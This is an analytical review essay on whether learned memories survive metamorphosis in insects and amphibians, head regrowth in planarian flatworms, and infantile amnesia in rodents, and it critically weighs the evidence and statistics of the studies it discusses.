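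The next day, each caterpillar spent ten minutes in a dark Y-shaped tube, with ethyl acetate in one arm and clean air in the other. An observer who didn't know how the animal had been treated recorded where it was at the end. Four to five weeks after training, the adult moths took the same test, walking instead of flying.

| Treatment | Caterpillars tested | Caterpillars' choice | Moths tested | Moths' choice |
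|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | No preference | 31 | No preference |
| Odor alone or shock alone (two groups) | 72 | No preference in either group | 51 | No preference in either group |
| Odor with shock, fifth instar | 41 | 78% chose clean air | 27 | 77% chose clean air |
| Odor with shock, third instar | 32 | 81% chose clean air, tested in the fifth instar | 15 | No significant preference |

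Another 22 caterpillars received the shock before the odor, and they didn't learn to avoid the odor. The aversion therefore depended on the odor predicting the shock, which makes it associative learning.

Blackiston and colleagues also tested for residue directly. They applied a gel containing ethyl acetate to the pupal cases of untrained animals, starting three weeks after pupation, and the 30 reported moths showed no significant aversion (p = 0.20). They also washed the pupae of trained caterpillars and report that the moths still avoided the odor. This second result is harder to assess. Its p-value of 0.438 presumably comes from comparing moths from washed and unwashed pupae, but if it came from a comparison with random choice, the moths from washed pupae showed no clear aversion. The number of moths is also unclear, since it is 31 in the text and 39 in the figure caption. The group that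 received only the odor is better evidence against residue, because those animals had the same exposure as the trained ones and showed no aversion.

The evidence that the training affected the moths is reasonably good. The reported figures imply that 21 of the 27 trained moths chose clean air, compared with about 41 of 82 in the three comparison groups. If training had no effect, the probability of a difference this large would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test.

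Among the trained animals, an individual's choice as a caterpillar hardly helped to predict its choice as a moth. Of those that chose clean air as caterpillars, 80 per cent (12 of 15) chose it again as moths, but so did 77 per cent of all the trained moths. Blackiston and colleagues interpret the 80 per cent figure as further evidence that individual preferences lasted, but the small difference between the two figures weakens that argument.

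### Does it matter when the caterpillar learns?

Moths trained as third-instar caterpillars showed no significant aversion, and Blackiston and colleagues conclude that they had lost the memory during pupation. They suggest that older caterpillars stored the memory in Kenyon cells that form later in larval life and keep their connections through metamorphosis. The younger caterpillars would have had only the early Kenyon cells, which lose their branches.

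The data don't establish that the moths trained early differed from those trained late. The late group's choices differed significantly from 50 per cent and the early group's didn't, but this can easily happen by chance when one group has 27 animals and the other 15. The study reports no direct comparison. Its figures imply that 21 of the 27 moths trained late chose clean air, against 7 or 8 of the 15 trained early. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 0.09 with 7 moths and 0.16 with 8, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

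Even if the difference is real, forgetting could explain it, because the moths trained early had about ten more days to forget before the adult test. They still avoided the odor at the end of the larval stage, which suggests that they did not forget quickly, but nobody knows how much of the aversion would have remained several weeks later in an animal that never pupated.

The proposed mechanism also depends on moths differing from flies. According to Truman and colleagues, only the early type of Kenyon cell forms the mushroom body in the fruit fly larva, so the late type couldn't store a larval memory there. The late type might be able to do so in a moth, which hatches with a more developed nervous system. Blackiston and colleagues didn't examine the moths' brains, and they say only that their results are consistent with surviving connections. Their study is evidence that a learned aversion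 can last through metamorphosis, but it doesn't show how much the part of the brain that held the memory changed.

### Conflicting results in fruit flies

Fruit flies are better suited to linking memory to anatomy, but the behavioral results conflict. In *Memory through metamorphosis in normal and mutant Drosophila* (Tully, Cambiazo and Kruse, 1994), larvae that received electric shocks in the presence of an odor still avoided that odor as adults eight days later. Odors alone or shocks alone had no such effect, which again counts against odor residue as the explanation. Two mutant strains with known memory defects, *dunce* and *amnesiac*, showed no detectable learning as larvae and no retention as adults.

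In August 2026, Poppinga, Mika and colleagues reported the opposite in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*. They first looked for conditions that should give a memory the best chance of surviving. They gave larvae sugar and then trained them in five sessions with 15-minute breaks. This kind of spaced training produces a long-term memory that requires cells to make new proteins. In each session, the larvae smelled two odors for a minute each and received shocks during the last 30 seconds of one.

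Poppinga and colleagues tested larvae and flies in groups and calculated a preference score for each group:

preference = (number on the side of the punished odor − number on the other side) / total number.

If 10 larvae go to the side with the punished odor and 20 to the other side, the score is (10 − 20)/30, or about −0.33. A negative score means avoidance. The researchers then averaged the scores of two groups, one that was shocked with the first odor and one that was shocked with the second. If larvae dislike one of the odors regardless of training, this lowers one group's score and raises the other's, so it cancels out in the average.

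Poppinga and colleagues also tested the most obvious explanation for a loss of memory, that the Kenyon cells prune their branches. Pruning starts when the steroid hormone ecdysone reaches the cells, so the researchers bred flies whose early Kenyon cells had a defective ecdysone receptor and a defective partner protein. In these flies, the larval lobes largely remained in the adult brain. In further experiments, they replaced the shocks with a high concentration of salt, which larvae also avoid and might encounter in nature.

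| Flies | Punishment | Larval groups tested after 5 hours | Adult groups | Memory in adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shock | 16 | 14 | Not detected |
| Unpruned | Shock | 12 | 8 | Not detected |
| Two comparison strains | Shock | 13 each | 8 each | Not detected |
| Unpruned and two comparison strains | Salt | 12 each | The other half of each trained group | Not detected |

Each group in the shock experiments contained about 30 larvae. All of the larval groups in the table showed significant memory five hours after training. None of the adult groups did, with p-values of 0.74 or higher. In the salt experiments, half of each group took the test as larvae and half as adults. Groups with better memory as larvae did not do significantly better as adults.

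### Why the fly studies may disagree

Tully and colleagues used eight training sessions, compared with Poppinga and colleagues' five, and delivered the odors in a steady stream of air. They also tested the adults two to three days after emergence, while Poppinga and colleagues waited three to four days in the shock experiments and five to seven in the salt experiments. Poppinga and colleagues acknowledge that a memory might have lasted into early adulthood and then faded. They doubt that the other differences matter, because their larvae learned about as well as those in earlier work and five spaced sessions are enough for long-term memory.

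Their tests also differed between larvae and adults. Larvae chose between two odors on a flat plate, while adults chose between two arms of a maze with air blowing through it. In the salt experiments, the larvae's test plate contained salt but the adults' maze did not. In the shock experiments, the adults received one of the odors at a hundredth of its original strength, because it strongly repels adult flies. Such changes can hide a memory, as they did in the adult flies whose reminders failed under different lighting. Blackiston and colleagues tested caterpillars and moths in the same tube with the same odor source, which may have helped the moths show what they had learned.

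The odor may also smell different to an adult. The larva's smell neurons degenerate in the pupa, and the adult's antennae contain new ones with a partly different set of receptors. If an odor activates one set of Kenyon cells when the larva learns to avoid it and a different set in the adult, it would no longer trigger the memory, even if the original connections survived. The animal would need some way to connect the old memory to new signals, and the biologist Michael Levin has proposed that the new body reinterprets its old memories.

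Poppinga and colleagues write in their abstract that metamorphosis erases conditioned memories in flies, but they acknowledge in their discussion that their experiments can't distinguish a lost memory from one that the adult fails to retrieve. A savings test on the adults could help distinguish the two, and so could a reminder too weak to teach an untrained fly.

Some of the memory may also have faded through ordinary forgetting rather than being destroyed by metamorphosis. The larvae remembered after five hours, but the adults took their test more than a week after training, and nobody tested whether the memory was still there when the larvae began to pupate. Experimenters can't easily separate forgetting from the effects of metamorphosis, because a fly doesn't stay a larva long enough to provide a comparison.

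The results with unpruned flies don't rule out anatomical change as the reason no memory was detected. Keeping the early Kenyon cells' branches in place doesn't guarantee that the input and output neurons keep theirs. Poppinga and colleagues know that blocking the pruning also preserves one large inhibitory neuron that connects to these cells, but not what happens to the rest of the circuit. If the output neuron that held the memory moves to another compartment, even an intact Kenyon cell loses its connection to it. The experiment shows that preserving the Kenyon cells' side of the connection wasn't enough to make the memory detectable.

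Of the two studies, Poppinga and colleagues' fits the anatomy better, and it found the same result with two kinds of punishment. But the study that found a surviving memory included controls whose results are hard to explain by residue, and no one has yet repeated its exact procedure and failed to find the memory. It seems more likely than not that shock memories don't normally guide adult behavior in fruit flies, but what happens to the underlying trace is still unknown.

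### Beetles, wasps and larval tastes

Poppinga and colleagues list reports of retention in several other insects, including mealworm beetles, a fruit moth and a parasitic wasp. They think the beetles are a plausible exception to their own result. In mealworms, the central complex, a brain region, already exists in the larva, and the mushroom body keeps adding Kenyon cells in adulthood. So less of the brain may need to change in the pupa.

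Many of the other reports involve exposure to a smell or taste without any reward or punishment. Wasps that grew up with menthol, for example, no longer avoided it as adults. This may be habituation, in which an animal responds less to something it has met repeatedly. House flies that grew up in scented sawdust later preferred that scent. These effects show that early experience changes the adult, but the change might be in the sense organs or in how the brain develops, so the adult needn't remember an association.

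*Larval taste exposure creates compound-specific behavioral modifications in adult Drosophila melanogaster* (Menon, Creighton and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-controlled example. The researchers raised fruit fly larvae on food containing papaverine, a bitter substance found in poppies, and moved them to ordinary food around the time they pupated. The adults then chose between sugar water and sugar water with papaverine. Females raised on papaverine avoided a 2 millimolar solution about as much as other females avoided 0.5 millimolar, so they were roughly four times less sensitive. The effect was still present at 8 to 10 days old, but by 30 days it was weak and no longer statistically significant.

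Leftover papaverine probably does not explain the change, because chemical analysis of whole adult flies detected none, although the researchers acknowledge that small amounts could have escaped detection. Flies raised on papaverine extended their mouthparts more readily when the bitter mixture touched their mouthparts, but not when it touched their feet. A general loss of sensitivity to bitterness would probably have affected both responses.

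The effect didn't extend to every bitter substance. Larvae raised on caffeine became less sensitive to it only if they were male, and larvae raised on denatonium, an intensely bitter synthetic compound, didn't avoid it any less. Menon and colleagues found that the papaverine effect depended on *dunce* and *amnesiac*, the two genes that Tully and colleagues had studied. This suggests that the effect shares some chemistry with learning, even though the larvae lived in papaverine throughout their development and weren't trained with shock or reward.

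This result is compatible with Poppinga and colleagues' failure to find shock memories. A larva that spends days in a bitter food gets far more exposure than one that smells an odor for a few minutes, and the effect may lie in taste circuits outside the mushroom body. The result still shows that a fly's larval experience can affect its adult behavior despite the extensive rewiring during metamorphosis.

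### Newts and frogs

Amphibians also metamorphose, but without a pupal stage. A tadpole keeps seeing, smelling and moving while its legs grow and its tail shrinks, so much of its nervous system has to keep working. Some circuits still change considerably, especially those that control swimming and, later, walking.

Two studies from the 1970s reported signs that amphibians remember after metamorphosis what they learned before it. Hershkowitz and Samuel (1973) trained crested newt larvae, and Miller and Berk (1977) trained African clawed frog tadpoles.

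Frogs can also learn odors before they hatch. In *Embryonic olfactory learning in frogs* (1992), Hepper and Waldman exposed frog eggs to the odor of orange or of citral, a lemon-scented compound, and the tadpoles later preferred the odor they had been exposed to. As in the papaverine experiments, the exposure came without reward or punishment, so the preference may come from a change in the developing sense of smell. The result is relevant to metamorphosis only if the preference remains after the tadpole becomes a frog.

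Even clear retention in a frog would be weaker evidence that memories survive reorganization than retention in a fly would be. Metamorphosis could transform the frog's body and rebuild its circuits for swimming without disturbing the connections that hold a learned aversion. To show that a memory survived reorganization, researchers would need to find where it is stored and confirm that this part of the brain changed.

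Amphibians have two practical advantages over insects. Researchers can test them repeatedly during metamorphosis, which would reveal whether a learned response disappears for a while and then returns. Researchers can also control the timing, because thyroid hormone triggers metamorphosis and a drug that blocks the hormone keeps tadpoles from changing. They could train a group of tadpoles, let half become frogs, use the drug to keep the other half as tadpoles, and test both groups on the same day. If only the frogs had lost the response, ordinary forgetting couldn't explain the loss, although researchers would still have to check that the drug itself didn't affect memory.

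## Do flatworms remember their training after regrowing a head?

Many of an insect's neurons survive metamorphosis, so a moth's memory might have stayed in them. Planarians, small freshwater flatworms, allow a more drastic test. An experimenter can train a worm, cut off its head and wait for the tail piece to grow a new brain. If the regrown worm remembers its training, some trace of the memory must have been outside the original brain.

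A planarian's brain has roughly 10,000 neurons and sits in the head, with nerve cords running back through the body. Stem cells called neoblasts make up about a quarter of the animal and can replace any part of it. In *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, Shomrat and Levin (2013) used a species whose tail pieces grow a working head and brain in about 7 days and finish regrowing in 14. Until the head has regrown, the tail piece ignores food, even when passing right beside it. The memory being tested must therefore last about two weeks in an intact worm, because otherwise ordinary forgetting could explain why a regrown worm doesn't remember.

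### McConnell's worms

In 1955 the psychologists Robert Thompson and James McConnell reported that planarians could learn to associate a light with an electric shock. Worms contract when shocked, and after many pairings they seemed to contract more often at the light alone. In 1959 McConnell and two colleagues reported that worms could retain this response after losing their heads. Worms that regrew from pieces of trained worms relearned it faster than untrained worms learned it. Hackenberg adds in *The Worm that Wouldn't Die* that worms regrown from tails did as well as those regrown from heads.

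McConnell then ground up trained worms, fed them to untrained ones, and reported some evidence that the memory had transferred. Other experiments tested whether RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, could also carry memories. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Decapitated Worms Regrow Old Memories Along With New Heads*, researchers in some studies cut off worms' heads and let them regrow in RNA solutions. Storing memories in a molecule found throughout the body would explain how a tail could keep one. But critics pointed out that the feeding experiments lacked proper control groups, and other laboratories failed to reproduce them. Those failures removed a possible explanation for memory in regrown worms, but they didn't show that the 1959 result was wrong.

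A more basic objection was that the worms might not have learned the association. Repeated shocks can make an animal more responsive to any sudden stimulus, which is called sensitization. A sensitized worm contracts at the light even if it hasn't learned that the light predicts a shock. To rule this out, experimenters give a second group the same lights and shocks at separate times. McConnell's former colleague Allan Jacobson used this control in the 1960s and reported that only worms given the light and shock together showed a large increase in responses.

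Most published experiments from this period reported positive results. One review counted 36 successful attempts to condition planarians with light and shock and seven published failures. The failures included work by the Nobel laureate Melvin Calvin, who tried several tasks with little success. Researchers may have published successes more readily than failures, but several laboratories reported the effect independently. By the end of the 1970s, most psychologists who had worked on planarians had moved to other topics.

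In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) tried to repeat Jacobson's experiment. They gave 12 worms 125 pairings of light and shock, in five blocks of 25, and gave 12 others lights and shocks separately. Responses rose by about 1.4 per block in Jacobson's data but didn't rise in the new experiment (−0.02 per block). A more recent training method also failed, in 42 worms of two species. Some of the worms were descended from one found in the Huron River in Michigan, where McConnell probably collected his.

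Kelso and colleagues also found that observers often disagreed on what counted as a response. Two people scoring the same footage agreed on 92 per cent of trials, but mostly because neither saw a contraction. Both saw a contraction in 2.25 per cent of trials and only one of them did in about 8 per cent, so they agreed on only 22 per cent of the trials in which at least one of them saw a contraction. All the early studies relied on this kind of scoring, including the 1959 report on regrown worms.

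The failure doesn't show that planarians can't learn. Hackenberg describes experiments from 2013 in which worms came to respond to a light that preceded a shock, while worms that received the light and shock separately did not. Kelso and colleagues accept that planarians may learn in other situations. They didn't test regrown worms or the feeding task that Shomrat and Levin used. But if researchers can't reliably produce or score the original response, reports that it survived decapitation are weak evidence.

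### The 2013 experiment

Shomrat and Levin avoided shocks and human scoring. They built on a 1962 finding that planarians start eating sooner in a familiar place than in a new one. They kept worms in groups of 20 to 40 for ten days in dishes with a rough, laser-etched floor, and fed them liver on four of those days. The control worms got the same food and handling in smooth dishes.

Each worm was tested alone in a rough-floored dish with a small patch of liver. A bright blue light shone on the quarter of the dish containing the liver. Planarians avoid light, so a worm would normally stay there only to eat. A camera system recorded how long each worm took to complete a three-minute stay in the lit area. The analysis left out worms that hadn't done so within an hour.

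The researchers produced the regrown worms by cutting off their heads a day after the last training meal, far enough back to remove the whole brain. They tested one set without any further experience of the rough dish. Another set had a refresher session seven to nine days after decapitation, in which both trained and control worms explored a rough dish for half an hour and then ate liver there until they were full. The researchers tested this set four days later.

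| Worms | Time of test | Number tested (trained, control) | Median time (trained, control) | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 days after training | 225, 229 | 6.6, 8.3 minutes | Below 0.001 |
| Intact | 12 to 15 days after training | 70, 70 | 5.0, 7.0 minutes | Below 0.001 |
| Regrown, no refresher | 10 to 14 days after decapitation | 171, 164 | 10.2, 10.3 minutes | Not significant |
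| Regrown, with refresher | 11 to 13 days after decapitation | 106, 104 | 7.2, 8.3 minutes | 0.027 |

The table shows how many worms met the three-minute criterion. Intact worms remembered the dish for about two weeks, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why the regrown worms failed without a refresher. The trained worms in that group had a slightly lower median time but a slightly higher mean (12.9 minutes against 12.6), so Shomrat and Levin's description of them as slightly faster is true only of the median.

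The result with the refresher is the main evidence for memory after decapitation, and it is fairly weak. It relies on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The researchers justified this by the earlier work on intact worms, but a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold. A second measure gave stronger evidence. Within eight minutes, 79.5 per cent of the trained worms and 64.5 per cent of the controls had met the criterion (p = 0.013, also one-tailed), though the eight-minute cutoff is fairly arbitrary.

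These calculations also treat every worm as independent, although the worms lived in groups. If the worms in one dish were hungrier than those in another, they would all tend to eat sooner. To prevent this, Shomrat and Levin fed both groups until they were full, but they warn that hunger strongly affects the results and that anyone repeating the experiment has to find the right level. That would make a failed replication hard to interpret, since the worms might have been too hungry or not hungry enough.

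### Faster relearning or a changed body?

The regrown worms showed something like savings, or faster relearning, rather than full recall. Levin and Shomrat write in *Remembrance of Brains Past* (the Node, 2013) that the worms "need a brief refresher", and Scientific American described this session as jogging their memory. But the refresher also gave control worms their first meal in the rough dish, and controls that had this meal were about two minutes faster at the test than those that hadn't. The refresher probably taught them something, although the two sets of controls came from separate experiments, so hunger might explain some of the difference. In the experiment where flies regained a forgotten fear of an odor, by contrast, the reminder was too weak to teach untrained flies.

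The experiment also doesn't measure how much training the worms saved. Every worm had a single refresher, and the researchers compared their speed afterwards. To calculate savings, they would have needed to vary the number of sessions between worms and find out how many the controls needed to match the trained worms.

The worms received no shocks, so sensitization by shock can't explain the result, but a change in the body still could. Ten days on a rough floor might have made the nerves in the worm's skin less sensitive to roughness, and the tail piece would keep those nerves. The regrown worm would then find the rough dish less disturbing, or learn more during the refresher, even if its new brain had inherited no memory. Shomrat and Levin raise a version of this explanation and say they can't completely rule it out.

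The researchers doubt that a simple reflex could explain the behavior, because the worm has to recognize food, leave the edge of the dish and enter a bright area. But the control worms did all of this too. Training made them start about a minute sooner, and a small change in sensitivity could be enough to cause that. The researchers could have tested this with a group that lived on the rough floor but always ate somewhere else. If those worms were as fast as the trained worms after regrowing their heads, the cause would be familiarity with the texture, not an association between the texture and food.

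Hackenberg instead criticizes the study for using a crude task and reporting only differences between groups, so readers can't tell whether the worms that learned best before decapitation also did best afterwards. If they did, that would be good evidence that the difference between groups came from the original learning.

Nobody knows where a surviving trace would be. Shomrat and Levin suggest that training might alter the neoblasts, which then build a slightly different brain. In the Node, they also suggest that cells outside the nervous system could store memories in their electrical signals. Neither study tested these ideas, and Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013), the university's own announcement, says that how the worms kept the memory "remains unclear". A less exotic possibility is that the trace is in the nerve cords. If training changed the cords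 in the tail, that part of the trace never had to survive a reorganization, because the tissue stayed in place and the new brain would only have to connect to it.

### Is there a replication?

No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of the 2013 experiment using the same task and refresher. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* (Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi, 2016) calls the experiment properly controlled, but Levin is an author of both papers. Two later studies using other tasks report memory in tail pieces, but both have serious weaknesses.

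Samuel, Hakes and colleagues reported in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (April 2026) that regrown worms remembered their training without any refresher. The worms naturally preferred a rough surface to a smooth one. The researchers put them in sugar solution on the smooth surface for half an hour a day, and after 12 days the worms preferred that surface. The researchers then cut six trained worms in two and let the pieces regrow for a week. Worms regrown from heads and from tails both spent more time on the smooth side, with corrected p-values of 0.046 and 0.048.

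Six worms are very few, and both results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Samuel and colleagues also had no group of untrained worms that had regrown. They did give six worms the sugar together with a drug that blocks dopamine, and these worms mostly kept their preference for the rough surface after regrowing. This makes it less likely that regrowth alone changed the preference, but the drug may have affected more than learning.

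The same study tested tail and head pieces soon after cutting, before they could regrow. The researchers placed each group on the surface they expected it to leave, so the untrained pieces started on the smooth side and the trained pieces on the other. After three minutes, 17 of 20 untrained pieces were on the smooth side, compared with 10 of 30 trained pieces. Samuel and colleagues count this difference as a significant effect of training, but it mainly reflects where the pieces started. After 30 minutes, 27 of 30 trained pieces were on the smooth side, compared with 4 of 20 untrained pieces. The researchers acknowledge that injury could affect how freshly cut pieces behave, and regard these tests as supporting evidence only.

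The other study, *Preservation of Conditioned Behavior Based on UV Light Sensitivity* (2022), is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers paired weak ultraviolet light with shocks, cut the worms in half, and exposed 20 tail halves to the light from the second day on, well before a new head could form. An image-recognition program classified each movement as more like a response to shock or to ultraviolet light. It classified 96.8 per cent of the tails' responses as shock-like, compared with 22 per cent for unconditioned worms.

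That is a very large difference, but training may not have caused it. The 22 per cent figure matches 26 of the 118 responses to ultraviolet light that the researchers recorded before any training or cutting, so they seem to have compared injured tails with whole worms. The program learned from whole worms, so it may classify a headless tail's movements as a response to shock even if the worm was never trained. Testing tails from untrained worms would have shown whether this happens, and testing tails from worms that had received the light and shocks separately would have checked for sensitization.

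## Are memories from infancy erased or only inaccessible?

Infant mammals keep their brains as they grow, so their reorganization is milder than that of a caterpillar in its pupa or a flatworm that has lost its head. They still forget much of what they learn early. The review *The Implementation of Infant Anoesis and Adult Autonoesis* reports that people lack memories of events from their first three to five years, a gap psychologists call infantile amnesia. Glenberg and Hayes (2016), in *Contribution of Embodiment to Solving the Riddle of Infantile Amnesia*, distinguish it from childhood amnesia, the faster forgetting of events until about age seven.

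Rats and mice show similar forgetting, although researchers can measure only the animals' behavior, not whether they recollect an event. *A critical period for learning and plastic changes at hippocampal CA1 synapses* describes an early experiment by Campbell and Campbell. Rats trained at 18 days old quickly forgot what they had learned about a place, while rats trained at 38 days or later remembered it much better. Young children's lack of language therefore can't fully explain infantile amnesia.

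There are two main hypotheses about why memories from infancy are lost. The brain may fail to store them, either because the trace never becomes permanent or because later changes destroy it. Or it may fail to retrieve them, as may happen with "went" when a child says "goed". Both failures can affect the same memory if part of the trace disappears and the rest becomes hard to retrieve.

### How new neurons could disrupt a memory

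The hippocampus of an infant mouse is still adding neurons quickly. They form in the dentate gyrus and send fibers to a neighboring region, CA3. Each fiber takes about two weeks to get there and contacts 11 to 15 cells. The new connections may exist beside the old ones or replace them. Either way, they can change which CA3 cells respond to a given input, so a familiar place may no longer produce the pattern of activity it produced during learning.

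Computer models had predicted that this process would cause forgetting. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy* (Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction by changing how many new neurons animals produced after learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers put a mouse in an unfamiliar chamber and gave it several foot shocks. A mouse that remembers the shocks freezes when it returns to the chamber. Mice trained as adults, at 60 days old, froze at every test up to 28 days later. Mice trained at 17 days old froze strongly after one day but much less after a week.

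| Animals | What the researchers did after training | Memory compared with untreated animals |
|---|---|---|
| Adult mice | Raised neuron production with a running wheel, drugs or the deletion of a gene | Worse |
| Infant mice | Lowered neuron production with a genetic method or a drug | Better |
| Infant degus (South American rodents) | Raised neuron production with a running wheel or a drug | Worse |
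| Infant guinea pigs | Raised neuron production with a drug | Worse |

Running affects much more than the hippocampus, so the researchers tested other explanations for the forgetting in adult mice. Mice given a locked wheel didn't forget. Mice that ran before training instead of after it remembered normally, so running didn't just make them less inclined to freeze. When a genetic method prevented running from increasing neuron production, the mice didn't forget. Running had no effect on a learned dislike of a taste, which doesn't depend on the hippocampus.

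Treatment that lowered neuron production in infant mice slowed their forgetting. Treated and untreated mice froze equally one day after training, but the treated mice froze more after a week. Mice with fewer dividing cells in the dentate gyrus also tended to remember better. The correlation was −0.46, so differences in cell division accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in freezing.

The experiments on guinea pigs and degus strengthen the case that new neurons cause infant forgetting, because these animals don't normally have infantile amnesia. Guinea pigs spend about 65 days in the womb, compared with 21 for mice, and both they and degus produce most of their dentate gyrus neurons before birth. Infants of both species still remembered their training after 28 days, but they forgot it when Akers and colleagues raised neuron production.

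New neurons therefore probably contribute to infantile amnesia, but we can't tell from these experiments whether the memory trace is erased or only inaccessible. An animal would stop freezing whether the new connections replaced the old ones or only prevented the chamber from triggering the old ones.

### Switching the memory back on with light

Some of the same researchers then looked for a way to reactivate the trace without relying on the chamber to trigger it. Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, bred mice whose neurons could become permanently sensitive to light. Active neurons switch on a gene called *Arc*, and in these mice, any neuron that did so while the drug tamoxifen was present began to make a protein that makes it fire in response to light. The protein carried a fluorescent label, so the researchers could also find these neurons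 under a microscope.

Researchers gave 17-day-old mice tamoxifen to tag the neurons active during learning, and trained the mice with shocks in a chamber. After 15, 30 or 90 days, they put the mice back in the chamber and switched a light in the dentate gyrus on and off to reactivate the tagged neurons. The mice froze when the light was on and mostly stopped when it went off. Tagged mice that received no light rarely froze. Neurons that are active during learning and can bring back the memory when reactivated are called engram cells.

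The light might have caused freezing for a reason unrelated to the memory, so the researchers tested three control groups. They trained one group without tamoxifen, tagged neurons active in the home cage in another, and in the third tagged neurons active in a different, harmless chamber the day before training. Light caused no freezing in any of these groups.

The recovery was incomplete. With the light on, mice trained as infants froze 14 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for mice trained as adults and tested at the same delays without light. *Episodic memory development*, a review of research on animals and people, describes the recovered memory as intact, which these figures contradict.

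Guskjolen and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the light makes all the tagged neurons fire together, which probably differs from their activity during natural recall. Second, infant memories may never become established in the cortex as adult memories do, so the light can revive only a poorer version. Finally, part of the trace may be gone. They conclude that infantile amnesia most likely involves failures of both storage and retrieval.

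This reading seems right. Something from the training must have lasted 90 days, though judging by the reported statistics, only 13 mice were tested at that delay. But no one knows how much a mouse with an intact infant memory would freeze under this kind of stimulation, so we can't tell from the low figures how much of the trace was lost.

### What information survives?

Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, obtained similar results with a different gene for tagging neurons. They tagged neurons in 17-day-old mice and stimulated them with light at 63 days, this time in an unfamiliar chamber. Mice that had received shocks as infants froze when the light was on. Mice that had only visited the chamber didn't, even though they had as many tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus. The difference must come from the shocks,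 so the surviving trace included something about them.

Freezing is a crude measure of memory because a mouse might freeze out of general fear without remembering a particular place. The researchers therefore tried two tasks without shocks. In one, infant mice explored some objects. When tested as adults, they treated a familiar object like a new one. But if they received three minutes of light before the test, they spent more time with the new object, as mice that remember the old one do.

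In the other task, infant mice learned which hole in a circular platform led to an escape. After stimulation in adulthood, they spent more time in the correct quarter than in two of the others, but not significantly more than in the third. Maps of their movements did show a concentration around the old escape hole. These results suggest that the trace can hold specific information, though the evidence from the platform is weaker, with only eight or nine mice per group.

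How researchers stimulate the cells also matters. In CA1, part of the hippocampus, four pulses of light a second made the mice freeze, but 20 pulses a second didn't. If they had tried only the faster rate, the researchers could have concluded that CA1 held no trace of the memory.

### Making the recovery last

In both studies, the mice froze only while the light was on. Power and colleagues also wanted the mice to respond to the chamber itself. In adult mice, they used light to stimulate neurons that had been tagged during a visit to one chamber in infancy, while shocking the mice in a different chamber. When the mice later returned to the chamber from their infancy, they froze more than mice that had been shocked without the light. They didn't freeze in a third chamber, so the fear was specific to the chamber from their infancy.

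The researchers describe this as permanently reinstating a lost memory, though the mice learned to fear the chamber from shocks they received as adults somewhere else. A trace of the place survived from infancy, and the researchers attached a new, false association to it. The experiment is good evidence that this trace could become accessible to natural cues again, but not that an infant's fear can return in its original form.

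### Mice that don't forget

Power and colleagues also found some mice that didn't develop infantile amnesia. They injected pregnant mice with a substance that imitates a viral infection, or with IL-17a, an immune signaling protein. The male offspring trained at 17 days old still froze in the chamber 8 and 15 days later. They also remembered objects and the location of the escape hole. The female offspring forgot the chamber as usual.

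When the mothers lacked the gene for IL-17a, the imitation infection no longer protected their offspring from forgetting. Stimulating the immune system after birth didn't protect offspring either, so the protection seems to depend on a period before birth. The males that remembered had more tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, and those neurons had more and larger spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive signals. These differences may help explain their better memory, but the correlation between the number of tagged neurons and freezing was modest (0.36).

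These males also showed repetitive behavior and spent less time with other mice. Researchers use such mice as a model of autism, but drawing conclusions from them about memory in autistic people would be a large step. On the question of storage, the result mainly shows that what a mouse learns at 17 days can remain accessible while the rest of its brain matures.

### Does the trace survive changes in the cortex?

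The tagged neurons in these experiments were still in place when the light reached them, so the studies don't show that a memory can survive the loss of its original cells. *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much those cells can change. The researchers tagged neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region that helps adults retrieve old memories, while 17-day-old mice received shocks. They later used a drug to make those neurons more active.

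Activating the tagged neurons in the retrosplenial cortex had no effect after 7 days. After 33 days, it made the mice freeze much more, especially in the original chamber. Activating tagged neurons in two other brain regions didn't help at 33 days. The retrosplenial neurons had lost many of their spines between the two tests, so at least part of the memory trace survived a considerable change in their connections.

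The spine counts don't identify which connections disappeared. Most of the lost connections might have been unrelated to the memory, or their loss might even have made the memory easier to activate. Jin and colleagues found that the two changes happened over the same period, but didn't show that one caused the other. The trace in this region also depends on other parts of the brain, and the experiment can't separate changes in those parts from changes in the tagged neurons.

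Bringing back a memory by activating certain neurons doesn't prove that animals normally use those neurons to remember. Activating the retrosplenial cortex neurons that had fired during learning could trigger recall, but silencing them didn't stop adult mice from remembering their training a week later.

### Reminders that bring the memory back

Rats can also recover infant memories without artificial stimulation. Travaglia, Bisaz and colleagues (2016) found in *Infantile amnesia reflects a developmental critical period for hippocampal learning* that a later reminder could restore a strong, lasting memory of something a rat had learned during the period of infantile amnesia.

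Five years later, Bisaz, Bessières and colleagues from the same laboratory examined when such reminders work, in *Recovery of memory from infantile amnesia is developmentally constrained*. They put 17-day-old rats in the bright side of a two-compartment box and gave each rat a shock when it entered the dark side. A rat that remembers the shock waits longer before entering the dark side again. A week later, the trained rats entered about as quickly as untrained ones.

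As a reminder, the researchers returned the rats to the box without shocking them, then shocked them in a different place two days later. The trained rats avoided the dark side of the original box immediately afterwards and still did so after another week. They didn't avoid the dark side of a different box, so the shock hadn't just made them more cautious.

Untrained rats that went through the same reminder showed no avoidance, and neither did rats that had received a shock in infancy without exploring the box first. The reminder didn't teach the response by itself, so some trace of the memory must have survived. But the reminder shock was as strong as the original one, and it might have helped the rats rebuild a damaged memory.

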